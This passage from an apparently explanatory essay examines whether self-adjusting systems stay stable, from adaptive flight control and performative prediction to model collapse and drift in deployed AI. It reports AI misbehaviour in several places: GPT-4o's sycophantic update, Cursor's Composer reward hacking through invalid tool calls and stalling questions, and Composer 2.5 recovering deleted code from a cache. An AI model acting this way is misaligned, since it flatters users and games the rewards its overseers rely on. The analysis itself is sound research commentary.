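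Engineers call this *bursting*. In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), the control theorist Brian Anderson showed that several widely used estimation algorithms can burst and then settle. "Persistency of excitation" means that the input keeps varying enough to reveal every property the controller is trying to estimate. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson attributes bursting in the presence of random disturbances to commands that lack this variety.

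A better algorithm can't remove the problem entirely, because the information it needs is missing. In *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997), Tsakalis described a simple way for bursts to arise in a wide class of estimation algorithms when the input is too uniform, and derived a lower bound on how badly these algorithms perform in the worst case.

During a long uneventful period, a system that adjusts itself may be losing information it learned earlier, so such a period is not reliable evidence that the system is stable.

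### What the remedies cost

Engineers have several ways to stop this kind of drift. The simplest is a leak, which makes the gain decay unless errors keep it up:

*k*′ = *gx*² − *sk*.

The leak subtracts *sk*(*k* − *k*\*)/*g* from *V*′. This term grows quickly when the gain is large, which forces *V* back down. With *s* = 0.01 and the same disturbance as before, the gain stops rising where *k*(*k* − 1)² = 100, at about 5.3, well inside the stable range.

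The drawback of the leak is a permanent error of about 0.23, over three times what the leak-free controller reached just before it started to oscillate. The leak also does harm when there is no disturbance. A gain of 2.41 then leaks down to 1 in about 88 seconds and keeps falling, which makes the aircraft unstable. A tiny error then grows until it is large enough to push the gain back up. After a series of such bursts, each smaller than the last, the error settles at 0.1, whereas without the leak it would have gone to zero.

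A *dead zone* switches off adaptation while the error is small, because small errors are probably noise. In the example, if the gain changes only when the error exceeds 0.2, it stops at 6. *Projection* confines the gain to a range the designer considers safe, such as 2 to 10.

| Remedy | Final gain | Remaining error | When the aircraft still becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | keeps rising | under 0.07 before oscillation starts | after about 20 minutes |
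| Leak, *s* = 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.23 | disturbance larger than about 6 |
| Dead zone of 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | disturbance larger than about 3 |
| Projection, ceiling of 10 | 10 | 0.11 | plant changes, e.g. *a* rises to 3 |

The figures in the table are for a disturbance of 1, except in the last column. Every remedy requires designers to know something in advance. For the leak and the dead zone, they need a rough idea of how strong disturbances can get. For projection, they need to know which gains are safe, and this can change. If damage raised *a* from 1 to 3, the stable range would shrink to gains between 3 and 9.8, and a gain at the ceiling of 10 would make the aircraft oscillate.

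Projection has good theory behind it. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth version of projection to solve the problem of unmodelled dynamics for one class of plants. These plants obey linear equations that don't change over time, and the controller can measure their full state. An aircraft near a steady flight condition may come close to meeting these conditions, but a plant with important variables that nobody can measure does not.

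Adapting more slowly sometimes helps, but it isn't enough on its own to ensure stability. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a criterion for when slow adaptation is stable. If *g* were ten times smaller in the worked example, the gain would still reach 16.2, but it would take more than three hours instead of twenty minutes.

Bursting needs a different remedy, because the controller needs better data. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that the variety of the input plays a major role in whether disturbances and unmodelled dynamics cause trouble. In the example with two unknowns, briefly cutting the control to zero would provide the better data, because the error would start to grow at a rate of 1, which rules out both (5, 5) and (0.05, 0.05). The drawback is that somebody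 has to disturb a system that is working well.

Even with these remedies, adaptive controllers are hard to certify. Engineers normally measure how much extra gain or delay would make a controller unstable. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, pointed out that these measures apply to linear controllers, and that an adaptive controller behaves like one only after its settings have converged. No equivalent measures existed for a controller that is still adapting, which is arguably when they matter most. Dydek proposed numerical substitutes and tested them on a model of the X-15.

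Control theory therefore gives a fairly clear answer to the weaker half of the claim, since some designs let a system adjust itself continually and stay stable. But self-adjustment adds ways to fail that a fixed controller doesn't have, and preventing them requires knowledge of the system it controls, limits on the adjustment, and data that keep testing that system. A large AI model has billions of adjustable numbers and no simple equation for its surroundings, so these proofs don't apply to it directly. Repeated retraining also has its own mathematics.

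### When the target can move

The deeper difference is that an adaptive controller can keep changing its gain but cannot change the reference its behavior is compared with. In the worked example, that reference is the correct heading, *x* = 0. In the MH-96, it was the formula for how the aircraft should respond. The modern controller that Dydek and colleagues simulated follows a reference model that the designers specify in advance to keep adaptation safe.

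Lyapunov's method needs this too, because *V* measures a distance and a distance needs a fixed point to start from. Suppose instead that the system sets its own target *r*, and that the target moves towards whatever the system is currently doing:

*x*′ = −*c*(*x* − *r*), *r*′ = *h*(*x* − *r*).

The gap between state and target shrinks at the rate *c* + *h*, faster than if the target stood still, so the system performs very well by that measure. But the state and target can meet at a value between their starting points. If *c* and *h* are equal and the system starts with *x* = 1 and *r* = 0, both end up at 0.5, and nothing brings them back to the original target of 0.

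Under repeated disturbances, the target *r* wanders without limit. Each random disturbance that shifts *x* by 1 permanently moves the target by 0.5, in one direction or the other. After 100 disturbances the target is typically about 5 from where it began, and after 10,000 about 50. Throughout, the gap between *x* and *r* stays small, so a monitor that checked whether the system was meeting its own target would detect no problem.

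A weak correction stops this, as in the earlier drift arithmetic. With *c* = *h* = 1 and one kick per second, pulling the target back towards 0 by 1% of its distance each second keeps the typical distance at about 5, however long the system runs.

That correction works only if the original 0 is stored somewhere the system won't overwrite it. An agent that guards its objective, like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, would store the original itself, including any mistakes in it. Otherwise, people have to keep the record outside the system and retain the power to enforce it. If a system sets its own final objective and neither safeguard is in place, the stability proofs of adaptive control have no fixed reference point for their measurements.

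## When does repeated retraining settle, and when does it run away?

An adaptive controller adjusts a few numbers continuously, but companies usually update AI models in rounds. They release a model, gather new data, train the next model on that data and start again. Mathematically, each round applies a map, a rule that takes the current model and returns the next one. Retraining settles if the rounds bring the model ever closer to a *fixed point*, a model that the map returns unchanged.

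A model can influence the data for its next round of training, by changing the people it makes predictions about or by producing text it later learns from. Without this influence, each round would be a new estimate of the same world. A self-improving system may also change how it learns.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. They write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and *D*(θ) for the data that the world produces while model θ is in use. Each round of retraining picks the model that would have done best on the latest data:

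θ next = the θ with the lowest average loss on *D*(θ now),

where the loss measures how bad a prediction turned out to be. Three constants determine whether this settles:

- **Sensitivity, ε**, is how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models differ by a distance of 1, their data differ by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance one would have to move the points to turn one set into the other.
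- **Smoothness, β**, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change a little.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, is the least curvature the loss can have. With a large γ the loss is a steep bowl with a single lowest point, and small changes in the data can't move that point far.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single fixed point from any starting model. The distance to that point can only shrink, so it acts much like a Lyapunov function.

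In their simplest example, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. The model is a single number, the outcome is 1 + ε times the prediction, and the loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the last round's data is the last round's outcome, so

next estimate = 1 + ε × present estimate.

This is the earlier drift arithmetic, with ε in place of *r*. With ε = 0.5, the estimates go 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2. With ε = 1.2, they go 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and reach about 187 after 20 rounds. There is still a fixed point at −5, but an estimate that starts anywhere else moves away from it.

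Suppose one unit stands for a default rate of 10%. With ε = 0.5, the bank's forecast settles at 20%. This forecast is exactly right, but half of the defaults are caused by the interest rates the bank charged because of it. With ε = 1.2, the forecast rises from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%, then stops at 100% because the default rate can go no higher. At that point the model correctly predicts that every applicant will default. Most real quantities have similar limits, so a runaway process may well end in a stable state that nobody wanted.

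Retraining can also cycle without settling. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app forecasts a jam and crowd onto it whenever the app forecasts clear traffic, an app that retrains on yesterday's traffic will be wrong every day. When the loss has no curvature, cycles can occur however weakly the data respond to the model, as long as the strength of that response, ε, is above zero. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which the retrained model alternates between −1 and 1 forever for any such ε.

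They also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using 18,357 records from a real dataset. The applicants could adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change these features only a little, but failed to settle when they could change them a lot. A gentler method, which moves the model one small step per round, settled for small values of ε even though none of the values satisfied the condition in its theorem, so the condition was stricter than necessary in this case.

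Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a fixed point can be far from optimal, even for the organisation that uses the model. In a version of an example from the earlier paper, a coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. Retraining settles at a forecast of 75%, which is accurate and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% has a lower error, 0.1833, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. Ordinary retraining never finds this forecast because it ignores the effect of its forecasts on the data. A system that allowed for its own influence could find it, and would also have a reason to make people more predictable.

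Often only some of the data depend on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data doesn't, the factor εβ/γ shrinks to (1 − α) times its size. Suppose half of the bank's data came from customers of other banks, 10% of whom default regardless. The runaway example with ε = 1.2 becomes

next estimate = 1 + 0.6 × present estimate,

which settles at 2.5, a forecast of 25%. The outside data stop the runaway, but at the price of a permanent error, since 40% of the bank's own customers now default. The fixed point also moves whenever the outside data change for reasons of their own.

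### Models that learn from their own output

A language model can influence its training data more directly, by writing it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied generations of models, each trained on the previous generation's output. Such models can get worse with every generation until they are useless, which researchers call *model collapse*.

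A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Draw 50 numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Fit a new bell curve to the 50 numbers, draw 50 more from that one, and so on. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average only 49/50 of the previous variance. After 100 rounds its expected value is

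0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

of the original. A typical run does worse and ends below 2%, because a few lucky runs pull the average up. Statisticians can remove the bias by dividing by 49 instead of 50, but a typical run still falls to about 13%. Random changes in variance multiply, and a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves only 96%.

The centre of the curve also drifts, by about 0.93 of the original standard deviation over 100 rounds. It typically won't drift much further, because each step is proportional to the curve's width, which is shrinking towards zero. The process therefore settles on a narrow spike in the wrong place, which makes model collapse a poor example of drift without limit.

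Most early studies assumed that each generation's output replaces the data before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) considered what happens if the data accumulates instead, as text on the web does. In the bell-curve example, keeping the original 50 numbers and everything drawn since holds the expected variance at about 97% of its original value, however many rounds follow.

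They prove a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If *c* is the error of the first model, the expected error after *n* rounds is

*c* × *n* if new data replace old, and

*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In round *n* the new points make up only 1/*n* of the data, so their random errors move the model 1/*n* as far, and squaring gives 1/*n*². Having more data isn't enough to keep the error bounded. If round *n* discards the old data but generates *n* times as much as the first round did, the error still grows, though slowly.

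| Round | Newest output only | Newest output only, but *n* times as much | Original data and all output since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 7.5 | 1.64 |

The last two columns come from the same sums used to determine whether a line of successors would keep its objective when the risk of corruption fell with each generation.

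The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, the error rose, and by the eighth round one model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When new stories were added to the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that kept the error from rising didn't have to come from people, but it did have to be a fixed set that later models couldn't replace.

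Results for images were less encouraging. A model that generated faces still got worse when data accumulated, although much more slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment with a different design and a smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation. They leave explaining the discrepancy to future work.

Keeping all earlier data stabilizes retraining partly by making the model slower to learn, which is a drawback for a system meant to keep improving on new data. By round 100, each round's new data make up 1% of the total. If the world changed at that point, a model that gave all its data equal weight would need about another hundred rounds before half of the data described the new world.

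Later accounts differ on how serious the problem is. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as a process that even a tiny share of generated data can trigger and that larger scale doesn't fix. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a model with a more hopeful prediction, that generations of learners can settle on a well-structured dataset, but the theory doesn't yet cover the nonlinear networks that practical systems use.

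Some of this disagreement may be over what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four things that researchers call by that name, from unlimited error to the loss of all but a few kinds of output. Whether a model has collapsed can therefore depend on the definition, as it would if 1% of its data carried a constant bias. Collecting more of the same mixture would never remove the resulting error, but the error wouldn't grow either.

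The outcome also depends on whether something outside the model adds information by checking its output, as the Python interpreter does in Absolute Zero. The bell curve gets no such information, and neither does a model that rewards itself for answers it already considers likely.

### Changing the way a system learns

So far the model has changed while the learning method stayed the same. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that rewrites its learning method can still learn reliably. By the standard definition they use, a family of models is learnable if some finite number of examples is enough, whatever the data look like, to find with high probability a model close to the best in the family.

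The answer depends on the model family's *capacity*, the largest number of data points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a model might sort points on a line into "yes" and "no" by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 1 can produce any labels for two points, but they can't produce yes–no–yes for three. Polynomials of degree 9 can produce any labels for ten points. A perfect score on ten points then gives no assurance about the eleventh, because some model in the family would have scored perfectly whatever the labels were.

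Suppose an agent raises the degree by one whenever that improves its score. If nothing stops it, it can eventually fit anything. Wang and colleagues prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the combined capacity of all the models the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. Limiting each step separately isn't enough. An agent that considers one model at a time has almost no capacity at any given moment, but if its rule could lead it to any model, the combined capacity is unlimited.

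One proposed rule accepts a change to the agent only if it passes two gates. The change must keep the agent within a family of models that has limited capacity and is fixed in advance, and it must reduce the error on held-out data by a clear margin. Suppose that the measured error of every model in the family is within 3 percentage points of its true error, and that each change should reduce the true error by at least 1 point. The measured error must then fall by at least 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 points. If it falls from 20% to 13%, the old model's true error is at least 17% and the new model's is at most 16%, so the true error has fallen by at least 1 point.

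This rule also limits how often the agent can change. If its true error starts at 20% and the best model in the family has an error of 5%, it can accept at most 15 changes. After that it has to stop changing, like a Gödel machine that can find no more proofs, unless people raise the limit on capacity. Raising that limit safely takes more data, because four times the capacity roughly doubles the uncertainty in the measured errors.

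The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can rewrite the gates. Any rule protecting the gates would itself need protection, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress.

The theorem supports the claim less than it may appear to. A system that loses a guarantee covering every possible kind of data may still learn from the data it actually meets. In one sense the condition always holds, because any program that fits on a one-terabyte disk belongs to a family with a capacity of at most about 8 trillion. In practice, learning depends on how large the capacity is compared with the amount of data. Wang and colleagues prove that some agents would destroy their own ability to learn, but their proof assumes that the agent gets a bonus for capacity itself and can always find a bigger family that fits its evidence at least as well.

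### When learning stops

A system can also fail by losing its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in neural networks trained continually over long periods, and called it *loss of plasticity*. The network may still do what it has already learned, but new experience changes it less and less.

This can happen, for example, with units that output zero unless their input passes a threshold. If training moves a unit's threshold beyond every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so training has no basis for changing them, and the unit keeps outputting zero. One remedy is to reset some units to fresh starting values. This resembles the repairs that kept most lines of successors intact in the earlier example, and someone outside the network has to keep doing it.

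A network that has lost plasticity won't drift much through learning, which counts against step 3 of the claim. But the loss gives some support to step 4, because retraining is one of the main ways people correct a model. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) build on their theorem to argue that a self-modifying agent should stay *teachable*, meaning that corrections still change its later behaviour generally, not just in single cases. Even without any wish to resist people, an agent that optimises for its task might drop concepts it needs to understand a correction, give corrections less weight, or reject changes that would make it easier to correct. Wang and colleagues therefore extend the acceptance rule so that a change must also preserve teachability. Testers could check this by giving the system a fixed set of corrections and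 measuring how much it changes.

Wang and colleagues have only thin evidence so far. In what they call a toy experiment, they trained a simple classifier either up to a fixed budget of updates or well beyond it. Accuracy hardly differed, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058. When both versions then received the same corrections, accuracy on new cases improved by 0.50 percentage points for the version that stayed within the budget and 0.44 for the one that exceeded it. The reported spreads, 0.39 and 0.33 points, are several times larger than the difference between those improvements. The classifier also didn't modify itself, so the experiment shows at most what ordinary overtraining does.

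People could still correct a network that could no longer learn, as long as they could restore an earlier version or train a new one from scratch.

### Which assumptions fail for large language models

Strong convexity is the assumption that most clearly fails for neural networks. If two units in a network swap all their connections, the weights change but the predictions don't. The loss therefore has at least two equally low points, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one lowest point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge if strong convexity, smoothness or low sensitivity is missing. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by measuring how the data respond to a network's predictions instead of its weights, so that swapping two units no longer counts as a change.

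Perdomo and colleagues also assume that releasing the same model twice produces the same data. This is unlikely to hold for language models, because text written by earlier models stays on the web and people's habits change. Their guarantee for finite samples is also impractical, because the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of features. At a precision of one in ten, ten features require roughly ten billion examples per round, and a document has far more than ten features.

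The assumption that data accumulate is more realistic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained the first three generations of its Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), presumably with a growing share of machine-written text. But developers choose which data to keep, and the largest language model in the experiments was thousands of times smaller than today's.

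The capacity theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed source. A model whose predictions alter the world violates that assumption, so the guarantees for performative prediction and for self-modification can't simply be combined. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that large networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts.

When these assumptions fail, retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle, but it won't necessarily run away. Self-improvement in language models has often stalled instead. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models which repeatedly revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds, and often can't fix an error even when shown where it is. Revising text is a shallow change, though, and a system that retrained its weights might behave differently.

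All of these proofs also assume that the loss function stays the same from round to round. Like the stability proofs of adaptive control, they don't cover a system that chooses its own final objective, because the fixed point could then move each round.

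## How have learning systems drifted after deployment?

Deployed systems rarely meet the conditions of these proofs, but companies and hospitals have run some of them for years and published what happened. Engineers use the word "drift" for almost any change in how well a deployed system works. Objective drift is narrower, since it means a change in what the system pursues. At least four different causes can lie behind a report of drift:

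- The world changed and the model did not.
- The developer changed the model.
- The model learned from its users.
- The model stayed the same, but its instructions or its memory changed.

Only systems that learn from users come close to what the claim describes. A model that nobody retrains keeps the objective it had when it was deployed, even if it now performs badly.

### Unchanged models in a changing world

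Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how the accuracy of prediction models changes over time after training. They used 32 datasets, covering the weather in Basel, flight delays at 15 American airports, waiting times at four hospital facilities and the prices of 11 shares. They tested four standard types of model on each dataset, from linear regression to a neural network. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a later date. They then divided the squared error on the later data by the squared error at training time. This ratio starts near 1, and a ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

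The models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 pairs. Some declined slowly, while others stayed accurate for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error barely changed but the spread of errors widened, so an average would have hidden the problem.

Vela and colleagues deliberately chose data without sudden changes. On one dataset, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network trained on the same data broke down after one. An unchanged model is a fixed rule, so its average error can change only if the data do. Vela and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the causes of ageing lie in the models and not in the data. Their results suggest that a change too slight to notice in the data can make one model much less accurate without harming another.

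Some errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even in airport and hospital data with no visible seasons. Errors varied more in a neural network trained on three months of weather data than in one trained on a full year. Anyone who watched such a model for only six months might have mistaken half a cycle for the start of a lasting decline.

The 91% figure includes every pair that got worse, however slightly. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, warns that the figure is not an estimate of how many medical tools will degrade, and describes degradation as a risk but not inevitable.

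Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds. He tracked their discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a system ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Calibration is whether the stated risks are right, so that outcomes given a 10% risk happen 10% of the time. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

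| What the system predicts | AUROC before release, in the first six months, and later | Calibration slope at the same times |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

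Taken by itself, a slope of 0.71 means that patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of about 83%, and those with a predicted risk of 2% have a true risk of about 6%. The underestimate may be more dangerous, because staff could leave those patients unwatched. The system can make both errors and still rank patients in nearly the right order, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the errors late.

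The decline went along with changes in how the hospital worked. Calibration was worse in periods when more inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, were missing or late. Changes in the patients' demographics had little to do with it. Missing inputs are visible at once, whereas a confirmed diagnosis could take two to eight weeks. The study covers only four anonymous systems in one organisation, and its associations don't prove what caused the decline. The predictions may also change the outcomes they predict, for example when an alert leads staff to treat a patient who then recovers.

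People can often repair this kind of drift with little effort. *Emerging algorithmic bias* evaluated three clinical models on data from 2014 to 2023, using a monitoring procedure that recalibrated each model when its calibration slipped. The model for deaths needed two recalibrations, the one for pneumonia four and the one for readmissions six. These recalibrations kept the calibration of the death and pneumonia models stable but did not restore their accuracy, while the readmission model recovered both.

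*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Silesian intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020, helps explain why a small correction to a model may be enough. It distinguishes level drift, where all the predicted risks are too high or too low, from structural drift, where the weight of each risk factor has changed. Resetting the baseline risk fixes level drift, but structural drift requires a new model. For 15 of the 37 risk factors, the link with death changed significantly between periods, even after adjustment for the other factors. These changes partly cancelled out, so the fitted model showed only level drift.

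### A developer's update that went wrong

Outsiders often can't tell whether a commercial model has changed or in what direction. When users argued over whether GPT-4 was getting worse, James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who had co-written a study of the question, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general. OpenAI said that by its own measures GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 and earlier versions. That comparison didn't show whether GPT-4 itself had declined, and the company had not released benchmark results for every update.

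Much more is known about an update to GPT-4o, a later model in ChatGPT, because OpenAI published an account of its mistake. The company rolled out the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive agreement *sycophancy*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

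An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 4 points, and each of three changes moves the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. After any one change, the frank answer still wins by 2.5 points, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem. After any two, it wins by 1 point. After all three, the flattering answer wins by half a point, and training starts to make it more likely.

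OpenAI's tests of the combined update didn't reveal the sycophancy either. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. User ratings were therefore both part of the training signal and part of the evidence that the training had worked. If ratings favour flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and testing.

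OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday 27 April had decided something was wrong. It changed GPT-4o's instructions late that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported the rollback as a response to complaints about the model's tone. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

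The model's preference for flattery comes closer to objective drift than anything in the hospital studies, since nobody at OpenAI authorised it. But people, not the model, chose the reward signals, ran the training and approved the result. Users' ratings affected the model only through that training.

### When only the instructions or the memory change

On Sunday night, OpenAI repaired the model by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message. This changed the behaviour of a very widely used product overnight without altering the model's weights, and OpenAI reports that it quickly reduced much of the harm. A careless or malicious edit could presumably spread just as fast, though restoring old instructions is much easier than restoring an old model.

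Memory played a smaller part. ChatGPT can store information about a user and draw on it in later conversations, and OpenAI found that this made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Drift through memory would be hard to detect before release because the model works from different notes for each user. It can pass a test with an empty memory and still misbehave for someone with a year of past conversations. The user can usually delete the notes, but if an agent relies on notes it wrote itself, as the hyperagents did in the laboratory, deleting them would also erase useful things it had learned.

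### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of a system whose behaviour worsened as it learned from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. On Tay's website, the company promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated effort by some users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

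Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a weaker example of drift than people tend to assume. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that anyone could make Tay repeat a message by tweeting "repeat after me" before it. A program that couldn't learn could have done the same. According to eWeek, Tay began by parroting people and went on to generate offensive conversations of its own, so learning may have played some part, but these reports don't show how much. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, described the failure as an oversight about one specific attack.

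Microsoft could stop Tay completely because nothing important depended on it. On 30 March, however, the company accidentally put the chatbot back on Twitter during a test, and Tay posted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

### Retraining every few hours

The closest commercial example of what the claim describes is probably Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and retrains its own models. Most developers release a new model every few months, but *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes a model that Cursor updated several times a day, using reinforcement learning (RL) based on what its users did.

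The model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

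The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's engineers chose that threshold, and the real formula also accounts for factors such as the size of the suggestion. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor needs new data each time because its training method works properly only on choices made by the current version.

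The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply almost no change in the number of accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. The acceptance rate rose because the model showed fewer unwanted suggestions, which the reward encouraged.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how each round collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if automated tests find no significant regressions. Each round takes about five hours. At that pace, a model could go through 200 rounds in six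 weeks, as many as in the longest of the laboratory experiments described earlier.

In a comparison on live users, Composer's code stayed in place 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor reported these modest improvements itself.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking. Composer issues commands called tool calls, for example to read a file. The engineers at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example was never penalized. Training presumably discouraged everything else the model tried on those tasks, which left an invalid call as the safest option. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

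In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. This was harder to spot because a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write couldn't count against it, and the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised. A feedback loop had pushed behaviour steadily in one direction, as step 3 of the claim predicts, until people intervened. The objective itself hadn't drifted, because the model was still optimising for the reward that the engineers had written.

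Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. This is a reasonable argument for programming, where code eventually has to run. But as they acknowledge, it depends on the reward capturing what users want. The GPT-4o update is a warning about this, because its first users liked it, and people who can tell whether an edit is useful may still misjudge whether a compliment is.

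Reward hacking can also happen without live users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that Composer 2.5 found ways around artificial exercises in which it had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code from it. Cursor discovered this with AI-based monitoring tools.

Composer keeps improving on new data, as in step 2 of the claim, but the company runs the training loop rather than the model. Composer also doesn't set its own objective. Engineers made every repair by rewriting the reward, and Composer had no way to prevent or reverse those changes.

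### Rules for products that keep learning

A regulator that approves a product once has a problem if the product then changes every five hours. Hospitals have mostly avoided this problem by not letting models retrain automatically. Vela and colleagues point out that retraining also carries risks, including *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

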